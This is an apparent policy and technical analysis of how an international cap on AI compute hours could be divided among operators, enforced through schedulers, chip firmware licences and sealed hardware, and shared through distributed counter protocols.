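**Efficiency benchmark.** Each operator's allocation is its output $O_i$ multiplied by a benchmark $\beta$, the hours that a unit of output ought to take, and by an adjustment factor $f_i$ that is normally one. For the allocations to fit under the cap, the benchmark has to be 0.8 hours per task. C needs only 0.73, so it gets about 40 million hours more than it needs to maintain its output. B needs 1.14, so it would have to cut its output by 30% or become more efficient. A task is hard to define because a data centre, unlike a steelworks that makes tonnes of steel, may answer trivial questions one day and train a model the next. An operator rewarded for the number of answers would produce a great many that take little compute.

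**Equal shares.** D receives 500 million hours, although its chips can supply only 270 million, and A receives less than half of what it could use. Unless D can transfer its surplus, 230 million hours go unused. Large operators would also have a reason to split. If A registered as two companies, there would be five shares of 400 million hours, and A would hold two of them.

**Population.** X has most of the chips but only a quarter of the people, so A and B would have to buy hours from C and D or leave most of their hardware idle. Real negotiations would probably start from a similar conflict, because American companies hold most of the world's AI compute while the United States has about 4% of its people. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* includes national caps on robots as well as compute. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that the robot caps will be the hardest part of the deal to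 negotiate, since there is no obvious way to set them that balances American and Chinese interests. China leads in robots and would lose under a per-capita rule, while the United States would object to a rule based on existing numbers. Their positions on compute would presumably be reversed.

**Auction.** A and B buy enough hours to run all their chips, C buys the remaining 110 million, and D gets nothing. If everyone pays the lowest winning bid, $0.60 an hour, the auction raises $1.2 billion a quarter. Past use and the number of operators no longer affect the allocation, so nobody gains by wasting hours or splitting a company. But a rich operator could buy hours to keep them from a rival, so the rules would need to limit how much one bidder may hold. Plan A's permits also go to the highest bidder, and holders can trade them freely, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative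 AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). Those permits limit chip production, which may still grow fourfold a year, rather than the hours the chips run.

At the auction price of $0.60 an hour, a free allocation of 800 million hours is worth $480 million a quarter to A. A seems unlikely to accept an auction without something in return, so a workable treaty might begin with free allocations based on capacity at a past date and later auction a growing share of the hours.

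### A reserve for newcomers and emergencies

All the rules except the auction favour the operators on the original list. A reserve would leave room for newcomers. If the parties hold back 5% of the cap, or 100 million hours, A's allocation falls to 760 million hours, B's to 570 million, C's to 380 million and D's to 190 million. A newcomer with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 80 million hours to receive the same rate per chip as the original four. The remaining 20 million could be kept for emergencies, such as computation needed during an epidemic.

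The reserve is in addition to the margin for metering error. With both the reserve and a 5% margin, the allocations total about 1,810 million hours, and A's share is 724 million.

Without a central body, each state could hold its part of the reserve and publish every withdrawal. Unclaimed hours should lapse at the end of the quarter, since operators would otherwise come to regard them as a bonus. The states would also have to check who owns a newcomer, because operator A could set up a subsidiary, move 50,000 of its chips there and apply for 80 million hours.

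### Cap-and-trade for AI

Bornstein and Bedi have worked out the most detailed allocation scheme for AI. To reduce emissions and help small companies and academics compete, they propose that a governing body give companies free annual allowances that the companies could sell or save. Companies that exceed their allowances would face harsh penalties.

They choose the benchmark rule, with the number of FLOPs a company performs as its output and watts per FLOP as the benchmark. A company's allowance is therefore an amount of power. Dividing it by $E_i$, the company's own watts per FLOP, gives the computation it may perform:

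$$F_i = \frac{O_i \times \beta \times f_i}{E_i}.$$

A company that needs 10% less power per FLOP than the benchmark may do 11% more computation than it does now. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total computation to fall with it. But if the benchmark $\beta$ and a company's power per FLOP $E_i$ fall by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same, so the industry saves power and may do as much computation as before. The scheme also bases each company's allowance on its own current output, whatever the others do, so the allowances need not add up to a fixed total. Enforcing a compute cap would require scaling them down to fit one.

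The scheme covers only inference for consumers, which would leave roughly half of the computation at a company like OpenAI outside the cap. Bornstein and Bedi think that a cap on all AI computation would be unrealistic and would damage research.

They also prove that companies use less computation under their scheme. In the model, a company chooses an amount of computation $x$ to maximise

$$u(x) = -x^{-k} - ax,$$

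where $x^{-k}$ stands for the model's remaining errors, which shrink as $x$ grows, and $a$ is the cost of each FLOP. The best choice is $x^* = (k/a)^{1/(k+1)}$. If companies can also buy or sell allowances at a price $b$, the best choice becomes

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{1/(k+1)},$$

which is smaller whenever $b$ is above zero. With $k = 1$ and $a = b = 0.01$, for instance, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

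The result does not depend on the company's allowance, because each FLOP costs an extra $b$ whether the company buys allowance or gives up the chance to sell it. A tax of the same size would have the same effect. The model also fixes the price in advance and lets companies buy as much allowance as they like. If every company in the numerical example held an allowance of 5 units, each would want to buy another 2.1 and none would be selling. In a real market the price would rise to 0.03, where each company would want exactly 5, but the proof leaves this step out. The proof therefore shows that companies use less computation when it costs more, but not that the total stays under a cap.

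It also assumes that no company cheats and that no company gains from outspending a rival. The second assumption poorly describes the AI industry in 2026.

### The record of emissions trading

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes nearly the reverse coverage. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits for it, leaving ordinary inference alone. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same work. This gives them a reason to invest in safety, but it loosens the cap. If every developer's permit requirement were multiplied by 0.8, permits for 2,000 million hours would cover 2,500 million. A strict cap on computation could use such multipliers only if none were below one.

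Christoph draws on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, though other policies and economic changes presumably contributed. A compute cap could repeat the early mistake if negotiators fixed $\gamma$ at 0.8 and then accepted inflated claims about past use. If operators claimed 3,000 million hours instead of 2,500 million, their allocations would total 2,400 million instead of 2,000 million. Negotiators can prevent this by setting $\gamma$ last, as the cap divided by the total claimed. An operator that exaggerates then takes hours from the others, which gives them a reason to challenge its claim.

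Bornstein and Bedi report that most of the large carbon markets, including those of the EU, China, California and South Korea, have given out allowances free. The aim is to prevent "carbon leakage", the movement of polluting companies to places with laxer rules. They expect "AI leakage" for the same reason. This argument for free allocation applies only if at least one state is outside the cap, since operators would otherwise have nowhere to go. If D moved its chips to such a state and the remaining operators took over its allocation, the world total could reach 2,270 million hours. Free hours would make staying cheaper for D, but inside the treaty it could still run its chips for only 74% of the time.

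### Export quotas as precedents

Governments have never rationed computation among operators, but the United States has twice written limits on the supply of AI chips into its export rules.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and about twenty other places could expect to be refused. Every other country received a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), an export-control measure of chip speed. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide to the rule, equates this to about 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the American government assurances.

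This was the equal-shares rule applied to states, and it gave India the same quota as Malta. Separate limits meant an approved American cloud company could keep at most 50% of its AI computing power abroad, 25% in middle-tier countries and 7% in any one of them. If A had been such a company, it could have placed up to 35,000 of its 500,000 H100-equivalents in India. These percentages restricted where a company put its chips but not how many it owned.

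Exemptions for small orders can let buyers exceed a quota. Under one such exemption, each buyer outside the bottom tier could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 chips, without a licence. Thirty buyers in one country could together receive more than the country's whole quota.

In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the text was still in the regulations when the next rule appeared. The quotas are therefore useful as an example of drafting, but they offer almost no evidence about how operators behave under them.

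The next rule took effect in January 2026 and made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. For each product, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the processing performance a seller can export to China and Macau at 50% of what it has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. The limit therefore rises with American sales. IAPS, an American think tank, estimates in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the initial limit is 900,000 H200-equivalents and expects it to grow by 150,000 a quarter before levelling off.

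Both rules limit how many chips a country receives, but not how much computing those chips do. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so 900,000 of them could supply 1,944 million H100-hours a quarter, nearly the whole cap in the example, for as many years as they last. The government checks the quantity only once, before export. IAPS points out that the government has almost no leverage after that, because an H200 cannot be switched off remotely and a buyer that already has hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more.

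One clause requires sellers to give the government a list of customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. Under a compute cap, a similar list would let inspectors compare a developer's rented hours with the records of each operator that rented them out.

### Quotas among rivals and competition law

If A, B, C and D met privately and divided 2,000 million hours among themselves, a court might well regard them as a cartel. American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight of proposals to slow AI development jointly, warns that courts could treat such agreements as restrictions on output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover them. A compute quota seems even more open to legal challenge because it assigns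 each competitor an explicit quantity.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over much less than an agreement to divide a compute cap. They argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement six days earlier, when Dario Amodei published his call to pace AI development and the others endorsed it in public. They say a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

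Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in the same essay he asked the government to mediate talks among the companies or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that safety work need not wait for an exemption (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A waiver for conversations would not necessarily protect a quota agreement that came out of them. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had also tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

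Officials have been unreceptive to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use both to keep competitors out. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

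The sceptics have a good point about safety research, since companies can already share much of it legally, but the point is weaker for a compute cap. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses a 2014 government statement that allows companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats, and concludes that this model does not necessarily cover coordination on output or the pace of development. Ferguson's worry applies especially to grandfathering, which would give existing operators the whole cap and newcomers nothing.

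Having states divide the cap avoids much of the difficulty. If Congress gave A its 800 million hours by statute, A would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with B. Even the plaintiffs accept that the operators could lobby for the law. A treaty might not be enough without national legislation, and operators in several countries would have to satisfy several competition authorities.

Checking would still need care because a decentralised cap relies on operators examining one another's compute use, and output figures are among the information that competition authorities least want rivals to share. Operators could send detailed records to state inspectors and publish only quarterly totals, but their competitors would then have to trust the inspectors about everything the totals leave out.

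## Making each site enforce its own allocation

Something at operator B's own sites has to stop the chips when B has used its 600 million hours. The methods differ mainly in how hard they would be for B to defeat. B could get round a quota in its own software by changing a setting. Getting round a sealed processor attached to every chip would take specialist equipment and a lot of time, but the processors still need years of development.

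### Job quotas and limits on power

Large data centres already run a scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips and when. To enforce an allocation, the scheduler would multiply the number of chips a job needs by the time it needs them, convert the result to H100-equivalent hours and compare it with the hours left in the allocation. If B had 5 million hours left, the scheduler would accept a job that needed 20,000 H100s for 10 days (4.8 million hours) and reject one that needed them for 14 days (6.7 million). It would reserve the hours when the job started, so that it could not assign the same hours to two jobs, and return any that the job did not use.

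Cloud companies do something close to this when they limit how many chips a customer may use, and Ansari rates such access control as deployable today. These limits should prevent an honest operator from exceeding its allocation by accident. But B controls the scheduler, so it could raise the quota or run jobs outside the scheduler, and outsiders would have no direct way to tell.

Physical limits work whatever software B runs. B's allocation of 600 million chip-hours is enough to run 277,778 H100s non-stop for a quarter. If B disconnected its other 97,222 chips and let inspectors seal the racks, the working chips could not exceed the allocation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on the same method as a last resort. If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the operator switches them off and the inspectors verify that they stay off. In the worst case,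 someone can cut the power to the whole facility from a single point.

Like a limit on chips owned, this limit is rigid. If the working chips are idle a tenth of the time, B loses 60 million hours. A limit in megawatts would be more flexible but easier to get around, because chips can run at reduced power. B could run all 375,000 chips at about three-quarters of their normal power, use no more electricity than 277,778 chips at full power, and get 810 million hours.

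### Firmware licences

Firmware is the low-level code a manufacturer installs on a device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes firmware that would make an AI chip stop by itself unless it had a valid licence. Other researchers had proposed the general idea, known as offline licensing, a few months earlier. Petrie worked out the simplest version that manufacturers could deploy quickly.

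The design relies on digital signatures. The issuer signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip stores the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. The process runs as follows:

1. The issuer writes a small file that names one chip, gives a licence number and states an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file and sends it to the chip's owner.
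2. When the chip starts up, or has spent its previous allowance, the firmware looks for a licence. It checks that the file names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computation.
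4. While the chip runs, the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on an AI chip running at the typical 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. Cycles measure how long a chip runs rather than how much arithmetic it does, so they suit a cap in chip-hours. Petrie chose them partly because every AI chip can count them, and partly because most chips probably have several clocks, whose readings the firmware can compare for signs of tampering.

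A similar system is already on sale. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. They also note that an unlicensed chip could slow down instead of halting. One design that Ansari describes cuts the chip to 1% of its normal speed. If B's chips ran out of hours on day 67 and continued at 1% until day 90, they would do about 2 million hours' worth of extra work, or 0.35% of B's allocation.

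The firmware design is limited by what a chip can store without power. The chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so B forfeits the unspent part of a licence whenever it switches a chip off. The record of used licences must survive a power loss, and the safest place for it is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept weekly licences for less than two years. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and wait for the issuer to sign it. This needs no permanent record, but the chip could not restart without the issuer.

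The sample licence also has no expiry date, so B could save licences in a slow quarter and use them in a busy one. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the issuer should ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used the earlier ones.

To prevent an owner from replacing the firmware, the chip must accept only code signed by its manufacturer and reject older versions that lack the licence check. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 can do both. These protections are weaker against people with physical access to the chip and the right equipment, though Petrie thinks it would be difficult to attack thousands of chips reliably this way.

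### Security blocks built into the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block has its own meter and controls a simple but essential step, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance reaches zero, that step stops and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging neighbouring circuits, whereas one successful attack on the firmware could unlock the whole chip.

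A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the chip's area. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the protections against physical attack that makers of payment cards have had to add. That may be right, but it does not seem to rule out the approach, because 10,000 blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of the chip.

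Each block generates a new random number for every licence and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The chip therefore does not need fuses to record old licences, so there is no limit on how many it can use in its lifetime. B also cannot stockpile licences, because each one must be signed for a block's latest number.

The number of signatures is a new burden. If each of B's chips had 10,000 blocks and renewed weekly, the issuer would have to sign 3.75 billion licences a week, or about 6,200 a second. A few servers could probably manage that, but O'Gara and colleagues still list licensing hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem. The requests also have to leave the data centre, and operators who isolate their networks to protect their models may dislike that. The blocks are part of the silicon, so nobody can add them to existing chips.

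### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" for each AI chip or small group of chips. It would sit between the chip and the rest of the data centre, where it could read part of the chip's internal state and all the data and instructions going in and out. It could count arithmetic operations as well as running time, and it could verify that a chip had been idle, so that idle hours would not count against B's allocation. It would not have to reveal the workload, because a signed statement that a chip had used no more than 1,600 hours in the quarter would be enough.

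A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect an intrusion, a mechanism erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. The enclosure is difficult to engineer. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that one modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving a way in. Enclosing a whole rack is easier than enclosing a single chip, but then nobody can replace a failed chip without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also think a nation-state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

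The rules arrive as software updates, which the guarantee processor installs only if enough of the agreed parties have signed them. The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Lowering the limit from 1,600 hours to 1,500 might require a simple majority, while new software might require a larger one. An operator could try to keep an old, looser rule by never updating, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor block the chip unless it receives updates regularly, for example every three months. Under a quarterly cap, the same update could carry the next quarter's allocation.

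All three kinds of licensing hardware work by withholding permission instead of sending an order to stop. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a stop signal by unplugging a cable or shielding the building, but blocking licences would only make the chip stop sooner. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip does not need a permanent connection for this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses hardware controls as an alternative to restricting AI models, notes that a chip can check a licence offline and that someone can deliver the next one by hand.

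Honest operators' chips also stop when licence deliveries fail. Petrie's embedded design therefore makes each licence last for days, which leaves time to restore the connection or find another route. Longer licences also delay the effect of refusing a new one, since a chip with six days left will run for six more days. That delay matters less under a cap than in an emergency, because those hours already count towards B's allocation.

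### Who signs the licences

A chip can require signatures from several parties before it accepts a licence. Petrie's firmware design includes, as one possible rule, signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. Petrie and colleagues also consider letting any one government sign, or requiring a majority of governments or all of them to do so.

Suppose a licence needs signatures from $k$ of $n$ signers. An operator can then exceed its allocation if $k$ signers are lax or corrupt, and $n-k+1$ signers can stop an operator by refusing to sign. Raising $k$ by one protects against one more lax or corrupt signer, but it also reduces by one the number of refusals needed to stop an operator.

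The table assumes five signers. Each has a 10% chance of signing an improper licence and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Signers who can block an operator | Chance that they block a proper licence | Chance that an improper licence gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | All five together | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five | Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
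| Four of five | Any two | 8% | 0.05% |
| All five | Any one | 41% | 0.001% |

Real signers would not be independent. If three of the five were close allies, a three-of-five rule would let them license whatever they liked and block licences for anyone else. If the only signers were two rival states, letting either sign alone would allow each to license its own operators without limit, while requiring both signatures would allow each to shut down the other's data centres. They would need to add signers whom both trust.

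The any-one rule can fail even if all five signers are honest. B could ask each of them for 600 million hours and collect 3,000 million, unless they compared records. A majority rule largely prevents this, because any two groups of three signers share at least one member, who would notice the second request.

Shared signing protects the cap only if it covers firmware as well as licences, because whoever holds the manufacturer's key can sign a version of the firmware that has no licence check. If one American company held that key, China would have little reason to care how many countries signed the licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, chips with embedded blocks would become permanently useless, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places.

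### When a licence issuer becomes a central authority

A licence issuer is a central authority if operators everywhere need its signature to keep working and it is free to refuse, even if it monitors nothing and knows only the chips' serial numbers. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, likewise identifies whoever holds the signing key as the governance authority.

Ansari expects many states to reject such a power, particularly those that import their chips, and notes that the IAEA cannot remotely switch off a reactor. Requiring several signatures divides the power among the signers, but a majority of them can still use it together.

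National issuers would divide licensing authority by territory. State X would license sites A and B, state Y would license sites C and D, and neither state could stop the chips at the other's sites. Each state would still be a central authority within its own territory.

Another way to reduce the issuer's power is to guarantee some computation unconditionally, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. If every chip could always run for 160 hours a quarter, B could count on 60 million hours, a tenth of its allocation, whatever the issuer decided. But if such a rule contained a loophole, nobody could reliably close it later.

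The arrangement that best fits a cap without a central monitor is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, which has no issuer. The owner of a chip locks it into a rule that even the owner cannot remove for a fixed period, and the guarantee processor proves to others that the lock is in place. B could limit each of its chips to 1,600 hours for the coming quarter if A, C and D did the same. Nobody would want to go first, so the operators could take turns, each committing perhaps a tenth of its chips at a time. They could also agree to renew the locks well before they expired, so that an operator planning to leave would give the others some warning. However, binding commitments need the guarantee processor and its enclosure, so they would not be available soon.

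### Turning B's allocation into licences

Suppose B has three sites with 200,000, 125,000 and 50,000 H100s. The sites would receive hours in proportion to their chips: 320, 200 and 80 million. This comes to 1,600 hours per chip for the quarter, or about 124 hours per 168-hour week.

If each licence is tied to one chip and one week, B will waste hours whenever its chips have different amounts of work to do. Suppose half the chips train a model around the clock, and the other half answer users' questions and need only 70 hours a week. Together they need 44.6 million hours a week, less than the 46.7 million B may use. But the training chips would halt early in the sixth day, 8.2 million hours short of what they need, while the other chips would leave 10.2 million hours unused.

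B would avoid this waste if the signers fixed only its total and each chip drew a new licence whenever it needed one. The signers would keep a running count for B and stop issuing licences at 600 million. They would not need to know which jobs the chips were running, and B could exceed its allocation only through metering error. The length of each licence would still matter, especially for the firmware design. The table shows the effects of licences that last a day, a week or a quarter at B's average rate of use.

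| Licence | Hours per chip | Time until a chip has burnt 100 fuses | Hours B loses if every chip restarts once (millions) | Most hours B could carry into the next quarter (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 18 | 100 days | 3 | 7 |
| Weekly | 124 | 100 weeks | 23 | 47 |
| Quarterly | 1,600 | 25 years | 300 | 600 |

*A restart is assumed to cost half a licence on average.*

Short licences waste less and give B less to carry over, but they would soon exhaust the fuses on a firmware-only chip. Weekly licences look like a tolerable compromise for firmware, and daily ones would be practical with embedded blocks. The signers could offset the carry-over by deducting any unspent hours from B's first licences of the new quarter.

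### What exists and how long the rest would take

Many plans for international AI agreements already assume that some of this hardware will work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these plans and found firmware licences in three and kill switches in four. One of the eight, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), combines licences with tamper-proof limits on FLOP to create a global "pause button" for large training runs. The paper acknowledges that some of its mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

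Ansari's review of April 2026 rates each mechanism on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Use on chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler quota | Deployable now, as cloud access control | Yes |
| Disconnected and sealed racks | Deployable now, as physical inspection | Yes |
| Firmware licence | Needs research and development, though some commercial building blocks are near-term | Yes, if the manufacturer issues an update |
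| Embedded security blocks | Needs research and development | No |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Needs research and development | Possibly, as an added or replacement part |
| Signing by several parties | Speculative, with no prototype | Depends on the chip |

Ansari suggests metering on the chip with the performance counters that chips already have, at least where operators cooperate, and moving to guarantee processors for international agreements. The existing counters are cheap to use but easy to manipulate, because engineers designed them for debugging. A guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through it would reduce performance.

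Engineers have built or simulated parts of these systems. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip through detailed measurements of its power use. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested ways to slow a chip by restricting its access to memory. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and cut its performance by up to 80% with very little extra circuitry. They aimed to restrain misbehaving AI systems, but the same circuits could help enforce a cap by slowing chips when their allotted hours run low.

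If an 80% cut began only when B's hours ran out on day 67, B's chips would do another 42 million hours' worth of work by day 90, putting B 7% over its allocation. The cut would have to begin on about day 61 for B to stay within its limit. The circuits also don't slow all work equally. Adding delay to the chip's shared cache memory slowed the generation of answers by 80% but hardly affected the reading of prompts, while shrinking the cache did the reverse, so a cap would need a combination that slowed everything.

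The full hardware would probably take years to put in place, though estimates are uncertain. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development, then four more years until enough of the new chips are in use. If chip companies began in January 2027, that would be between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range for hardware built into the chip, 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. They think two to four years might be enough if a firmware update or an added component is easy to integrate. For firmware licences alone, Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment about a year.

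These estimates may be too optimistic for a cap on total computation. Petrie and Aarne count old chips as displaced once they are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models, but an old chip used to answer users' questions still adds hours to the world total. The share of chips without licensing hardware will shrink only as operators replace them, and only if every manufacturer, including Huawei and Nvidia, fits that hardware to new chips.

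In the meantime, inspectors could apply the physical method to the old chips and licences to the new ones. Suppose 150,000 of B's chips cannot accept licences. The treaty could count each one as running for the whole quarter, even if it sat idle. That would use 324 million of B's 600 million hours and leave 276 million for its 225,000 new chips. B could choose how many old chips to keep. Every 10,000 it let inspectors disconnect and seal would free 21.6 million hours for the new ones.

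## Transferring unused allowance between operators

Fixed allocations keep the total under the cap, but they waste hours when demand shifts. Suppose D loses customers and will use only 150 million of its 200 million hours, while B needs 650 million but has 600 million. B will have to stop its chips while 50 million of D's hours go unused. If D transfers those hours to B, both operators gain and the cap still holds. The total depends on the order in which they change their limits, but not on the price they agree on.

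Saving leftover allowance, as Bornstein and Bedi would permit, in effect transfers it from one quarter to the next. If D saved its 50 million hours, the next quarter's total could reach 2,050 million, so a cap that has to hold in every quarter cannot allow saving.

Database researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, because shops, banks and airlines often have several computers drawing on one stock. Most of their work covers subjects such as inventories, aircraft and web traffic, so applying their methods to a compute cap is an inference. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is the work closest to AI. It adapts the methods to budgets that AI agents share, such as a limit of 100 paid requests, but does not discuss data centres.

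### Escrow, demarcation and bounded counters

A database traditionally protects a number by locking it. While one program changes the stock of an item, every other program has to wait, even if the first is waiting for a customer to decide. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposes locking only the quantity requested. If a shop has 100 items and a customer is considering 10, the database puts 10 in escrow and lets other customers buy the remaining 90. It grants a new request only if it could honour that request whatever happens to the earlier ones. O'Neil compares this to a company that moves the money for a risky overseas deal into a separate account. If the telephone line fails halfway through, the deal is left unresolved, but the company can still spend the rest of its money.

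O'Neil designed the method for a single database. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) extended local limits to stock held in separate places. In its example, two air bases have 80 planes each and must keep at least 100 between them. Each base gets a minimum of 50, so it can send away 30 planes without asking the other. A base can raise its minimum at any time, but it can lower it only after hearing that the other base has raised its own, which the other base may refuse to do. For one base to lower its minimum to 40, the other must first raise its own to 60.

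The giver has to lower its limit before the receiver raises its own, because otherwise their combined limits could push the total above the cap. The giver also cannot lower its limit below what it has already used. If D had used 170 million of its 200 million hours, it could give away at most 30 million. Hours covered by licences that D's chips already hold count as used, because the chips can run until those licences expire. If the licences covered the whole quarter, D would have nothing to give even on the first day, whereas weekly licences would commit only about 16 million hours at a time.

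The demarcation protocol sends each change as an amount to add. If D's message "add 50 million" arrived twice and B failed to notice, B's limit would rise to 700 million. The "bounded counter" that Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) describe in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* avoids this by sending running totals. Applied to the cap, every operator would keep a table in which $R_{ii}$ is operator $i$'s starting allocation, $R_{ij}$ is everything $i$ has given $j$ so far this quarter, and $U_i$ is what $i$ has used. Operator $i$'s remaining allowance is

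$$h_i = R_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ji} - \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij} - U_i.$$

When an operator receives someone else's table, it keeps the larger of the two values for each entry, so a late or repeated message does no harm. In the sum over all operators, each transfer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the transfers cancel:

$$\sum_i h_i = \sum_i R_{ii} - \sum_i U_i.$$

If no operator lets its own $h_i$ fall below zero, total use cannot exceed the starting allocations. Each operator can check its own $h_i$ without up-to-date information from the others. Only D records what D has used or given away, so D always knows those figures exactly. If D has not yet heard of a transfer from another operator, it underestimates its allowance, so the delay cannot lead it to use too much.

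Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter across three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. Starting from 6,000 units, ordinary counters that each site could update freely exceeded the limit, and the excess grew with the number of users, while the bounded counter never exceeded it. Sites that ran low asked a better-supplied site for half the difference between their balances, and no site gave away more than half of what it had. If B had 20 million hours left and D had 120 million, B would ask for 50 million and both would end up with 70 million. B's information about D might be out of date, but the worst result would be a refused request.

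### D gives B 50 million hours

The table shows the four operators' limits, in millions of hours, when D and B make the transfer in each order.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Safe order: D lowers its limit | 800 | 600 | 400 | 150 | 1,950 |
| Safe order: B hears of it and raises its own | 800 | 650 | 400 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Wrong order: B raises its limit | 800 | 650 | 400 | 200 | 2,050 |
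| Wrong order: D hears of it and lowers its own | 800 | 650 | 400 | 150 | 2,000 |

Both orders produce the same limits if every message arrives. If the message between D and B is lost, the safe order leaves the limits at a total of 1,950 million hours, with 50 million hours that neither operator can use. The wrong order leaves them at a total of 2,050 million. Resending the message may not correct this excess, because D may have used more than 150 million hours by then.

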